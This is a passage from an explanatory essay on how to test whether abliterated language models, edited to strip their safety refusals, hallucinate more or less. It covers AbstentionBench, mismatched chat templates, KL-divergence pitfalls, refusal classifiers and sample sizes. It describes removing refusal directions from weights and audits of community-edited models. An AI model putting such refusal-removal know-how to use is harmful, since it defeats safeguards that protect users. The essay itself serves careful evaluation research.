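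AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, measures abstention directly. It combines 20 question sets, with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention and others that a model should answer. For some of the mathematics and science questions, the team took solvable problems and deleted the information needed to solve them. A model that abstains on everything would therefore do well on the altered problems but badly on the intact ones.

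The test measures two rates that can move in opposite directions. Recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. Precision is the share of its abstentions that were called for. In the invented example, if we count all 400 unknown questions as calling for abstention, recall falls from 70% to 65% after the edit, while precision rises from 70% to 90%. The edited model abstains slightly less often when it should, but it also abstains far less often on questions it can answer.

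Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because the models they tested rarely abstained without reason. An edit aimed at refusals might help mainly by improving precision, but it could also lower recall, so a tester who reported only one of these measures could miss either the benefit or the harm.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of questions. Models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with no known answer and hardly ever on one set of medical questions. More accurate models tended to abstain better on mathematics problems with missing information, but worse on questions whose answers had changed since training. An edited model could improve on one set and get worse on another, and its maker could truthfully publish only the improvement.

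Questions about real but obscure facts don't fit AbstentionBench's categories well, so the benchmark would need a supplement before it could show whether an edited model makes up authors and dates.

### When the files differ

A comparison isolates the effect of an edit only if nothing else differs between the two models. In a pilot for *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła compared an original model with an abliterated version, but different programs had compressed the two to four bits per weight. The setup also included a patched chat template, the short script that turns a conversation into the text a model reads.

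In the pilot, low-confidence predictions disappeared after abliteration, which suggested that it had removed the model's doubt. But when a model was given the same evidence five times, its prediction changed in 45% of cases. Fafuła then repeated the work with uncompressed files, and that figure fell to between 5% and 9%. The abliterated Gemma model now reported low confidence more often than the original, reversing the pilot's finding. Only the drop in words of doubt appeared in both runs.

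For the new comparison, Fafuła computed a digital fingerprint of every weight file, configuration file and chat template. He also checked that both models in a pair received the same number of tokens for each prompt. The token counts matched in all 1,080 cases for the Qwen models, but not for the abliterated Gemma model, because huihui-ai had published it with an outdated template. That template wrapped the instructions in stray brackets and quotation marks and turned line breaks into code. Fafuła discarded all the results for that model and collected them again with the original's template.

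He concludes that such faults are typical in studies of community models. Two cases in one project can't establish that, but a separate audit found more. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* (2026) compared twelve community edits of one Google model, and six had faulty configuration files that the auditor had to repair before testing. Those faults are obvious, but a wrong template is harder to notice because the model still produces fluent answers.

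Rounding can also erase most of an edit. Two of the twelve edits were small add-ons that their maker had also merged into the model's 16-bit weights. The changes were about a tenth of the smallest step the format can record for weights of that size, so most of them were lost. Someone who tested the merged files would mostly have been testing the original model, and might have concluded that the edit had no side effects.

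### Labels and undisclosed methods

The word "abliterated" in a model's name doesn't show how the maker changed the model or whether the maker also trained it on new text. Even huihui-ai, whose models appear in several of the studies discussed earlier, has not fully published its procedure.

A tester can check part of this by subtracting the original weights from the edited ones. Weights are stored in large tables, and removing a single direction changes each table by an amount that equals one column of numbers multiplied by one row. Abliterlitics found this pattern in several of the twelve models. One model with "abliterated" in its name had changes in 93% of its tables but did not show the pattern. Its maker keeps the method private, and the audit describes the result as resembling retraining. The model lost 17 points on TruthfulQA and 22 on a harder version of MMLU.

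A more complicated pattern in this comparison can't prove that the maker retrained the model, because an edit that removes several directions also leaves one. But it is a good reason not to use that model as evidence about abliteration.

A tester can check whether a particular model hallucinates less without knowing how it was modified. For example, a tester could check the Apollo Raines models even though the tool used to modify them is proprietary. Knowing the method matters for claims that removing refusals caused the change.

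### What KL divergence can miss

Makers often publish a KL divergence as evidence that an edit did not change ordinary behaviour. For each possible first token of a response, they multiply the original model's probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the edited model's probability, then add up the results. Identical models score 0. The published figure is usually an average over about 100 harmless prompts.

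An average like this can stay low while the model's behaviour on hard questions changes completely. Suppose that on questions it can't answer, the original begins an admission of ignorance 80% of the time and an answer 20% of the time, and that the edit reverses these figures. If each kind of response has its own opening word, the KL divergence on such a question is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) = 0.83

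If 10 of the 100 prompts are questions like this and nothing changes on the other 90, the average is 0.083, which is below the limit of 0.1 that Young used when selecting edits. Harmless test prompts are mostly everyday requests, so the real share of unanswerable questions may be much lower than a tenth.

A fabricated answer and an abstention may start with the same token. "The novel was written by Anna Reyes" and "The novel doesn't seem to exist" both begin with "The", so a model could switch from the second to the first without any change in its first-token KL divergence.

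Young bases the warning that a low first-token KL divergence doesn't guarantee preserved abilities on 56 edited models. Across these models, the rank correlation between that measure and changes in ability was only −0.03. A measure that covered whole answers had a stronger correlation of −0.48, with models whose answers had drifted further tending to lose more ability. The search had kept every edit at a KL divergence of 0.1 or less, so the −0.03 correlation shows only that differences among low values are uninformative.

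A high KL divergence seems to be a warning sign. In the Abliterlitics audit, the three edits with a divergence above 0.5 lost between 7.3 and 17.2 points on TruthfulQA. But a low divergence doesn't show that an edit preserved truthfulness, since the four edits below 0.1 still lost between 1.6 and 4.6 points.

Comparing figures published by different makers is even riskier because they use different prompts and methods. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) found that even edits made with the same program, Heretic, had KL divergences ranging from 0.043 to 1.646 across eight models. Heretic produced the lowest KL divergence in that comparison, but two simpler programs damaged arithmetic less on average.

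A single average can mislead. For huihui-ai's version of the Google model, the mean KL divergence was 0.84 and the median only 0.08. The model's outputs must have changed a great deal on a few prompts and very little on most, and a tester would want to know which prompts produced the large changes.

### Misreading the responses

Counting phrases such as "I'm sorry" does not distinguish safety refusals from admissions of ignorance, and it becomes less reliable after abliteration. Young compared a phrase count with WildGuard, a language model trained to recognize refusals, and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.73 for original models, about 0.4 for edited ones, and 0.18 for eight models that other people had published.

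One reason is that edited models may comply at length and then add a disclaimer, which a phrase count records as a refusal. When Young counted phrases only near the start of each response, the two methods gave the same refusal rate on average, but they differed by 7 percentage points on a typical model, in either direction. No person checked the labels, so these figures can't establish which method was right.

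The Abliterlitics audit found gaps of up to 13 points between a phrase-based classifier and a language-model judge. The gaps widened to 16–19 points in two tests with the model's written reasoning switched on. Switching on reasoning also raised the classifier's measure of the original model's compliance with harmful requests from 18.8% to 33.5%. Measurement errors that large could explain most of this rise, even if the model's behaviour hardly changed.

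Language-model judges are usually better, but they also make mistakes. The judge in AbstentionBench agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it mislabels 12% of abstentions and 12% of other responses, the measured abstention rates in the invented example would be 42.4% and 34.0% instead of the true 40% and 29%. The difference between the models would shrink from 11 points to 8.4.

Errors that affect the two models differently are worse, because they can make the models appear to differ when they don't. If an edit makes a model's admissions of ignorance blunter and the judge misses a tenth of the blunt ones, the edited model will seem to abstain less even when it doesn't. Kirichenko and colleagues checked their judge on responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so its accuracy on abliterated models is unknown.

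A sound test also has to account for unfinished responses. Huihui-ai's version of the Google model never finished its reasoning on 24% of arithmetic problems, compared with 8% for the original. A scorer who counted blank responses as abstentions would mistake this fault for caution. Excluding them could also mislead. The edited model was almost as accurate as the original on the problems it finished, but the unfinished ones may have been harder.

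### Abstention that comes from the prompt

Prompting can change how often a model abstains, even when the model hasn't been edited. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question) increased abstention. A host that added such instructions to an edited model could make it hallucinate less, and users might attribute the improvement to the edit.

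Even the list of permitted answers can affect how often a model abstains. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on logic problems whose conclusions were all definitely true or false. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

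Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and asked again about the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would get 50%. The researchers take this as evidence that the models abstained because of bias rather than inability. But a model that could solve only a third of these problems and guessed the rest would also score about 66%. Much of the abstention may therefore have been reasonable. The effect was also very small on ordinary multiple-choice questions, including medical ones.

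This still matters when comparing an original model with its edited version. If the edit makes a model less likely to pick an extra option such as "Unknown", its abstention rate will fall on tests that offer one, even if it recognizes gaps in its knowledge as well as before. Open-ended questions without an "Unknown" option are closer to what users ask.

### Too few questions and too few edits

Many makers of modified models test them on about 100 prompts. If a model answers 20% of questions wrongly, the 95% margin of error is about ±8 percentage points with 100 questions and ±3 with 790, the number of questions in the forum study of TruthfulQA. For the difference between two such models tested on separate questions, the margin is about ±11 points with 100 questions each and ±4 with 790 each.

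Neither claim in the invented example would pass this check, because both changes are smaller than their margins of error. Errors per answer fell from 20.0% to 19.7%, with a margin of about 4 points, and errors per question rose from 12% to 14%, with a margin of about 3. Reducing the second margin to 2 points would take roughly 2,200 questions per model.

Testing the original and modified models on the same questions can help a lot, if the tester reports how individual answers changed. If 20 abstentions became wrong answers and no other answer switched between right and wrong, chance would be unlikely to explain the 20 extra errors. If 70 answers became wrong and 50 stopped being wrong, the net increase would still be 20, but chance could easily explain it.

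A claim about abliteration in general requires tests of several edited models, because testing only one can't show how much results vary between edits, however many questions the test includes. Abliteration programs often search through many possible edits, starting from random choices. When Young repeated ten searches with different random choices, the share of harmful requests that the edited model refused changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. Hallucination rates may vary less, but no one seems to have measured this.

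### A sound test

The tester would make the edited versions from the original model's files. The original and edited versions would all use the same chat template, number format, system prompt and generation settings, and the tester would confirm that they received identical tokens. To assess a model that people already download, the tester should also run it exactly as its maker supplies it, since a bad template affects users even if the edit didn't cause the problem.

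The test should include questions that the original model can answer and questions that it can't. The second group should cover real but obscure facts as well as invented names, false premises and missing details. Harmless questions that sound alarming should form a separate group, because correct answers to questions the original model needlessly refused could hide an increase in made-up facts elsewhere. One weakness of TruthfulQA is that models may have seen its questions in training. Writing some of the test questions after the models' release would reduce that risk.

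To decide what the original model "knows", the tester could ask each question several times and count it as known if the model is consistently right. The final comparison must then use fresh responses. If the tester reused the responses that classified the questions, the original would score perfectly on the "known" ones by construction, and the edited model would look worse even if it were equally good.

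For each group, the tester would publish the number of right answers, wrong answers, abstentions, safety refusals and unfinished responses. Readers could then calculate errors per answer, errors per question, recall and precision. For longer answers, the tester would also report the number of false side details and the answers' length, because a model can make fewer errors by writing less. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories for answers that hedge or are partly correct.

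Two controls would help explain any change. One is a set of edits that ablate random directions, matched in size to the refusal edit. If these raise or lower the error rate as much as the refusal edit does, the cause is general disturbance to the model, not the loss of refusals. The other is the unedited model with an instruction to admit ignorance. If a maker claims that editing the weights reduced hallucination, the edited model should hallucinate less than the unedited model does with that instruction.

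The number of edits a test needs depends on how much their results vary. Young estimated a standard deviation of about 9 points in refusal rates between repeated searches. If hallucination rates varied as much, an average over five edits would have a margin of error of about ±11 points, and an average over 20 would still have one of about ±4. A small pilot could measure the actual variation before the tester decides how many edits to include.

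Whoever judges the responses shouldn't know which model wrote them. The tester can shuffle the responses and remove the models' names, although an edited model's style may still identify it. If a language model does most of the judging, people should check a sample of its ratings for every model version and report its error rate for each.

Finally, before collecting any data, the tester should publish a plan that includes the main measure, the definition of abstention and the rules for excluding responses. Fafuła settled his list of doubt words only after his run, and his result depended on which words he counted. The abliterated Gemma model expressed less doubt than the original when he counted only uncertainty words, but more when he also counted concessions. He reported both counts.

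A sensible main measure for a claim of reduced hallucination would be wrong answers per question, with a limit on how many right answers the edited model may lose. The edited model in the invented example would fail because its wrong answers rose from 120 to 140, though its maker could truthfully advertise 90 more right answers.

An amateur could carry out much of a sound test. The Abliterlitics audit of thirteen models, including the original, took about 165 hours of computing on one high-end home graphics card, spread over three and a half weeks. About a quarter of that time went on failed runs and rechecking. The audit used a language model to judge 5,200 responses but did not have people check those judgments, which would probably be the most laborious part of a sound test.
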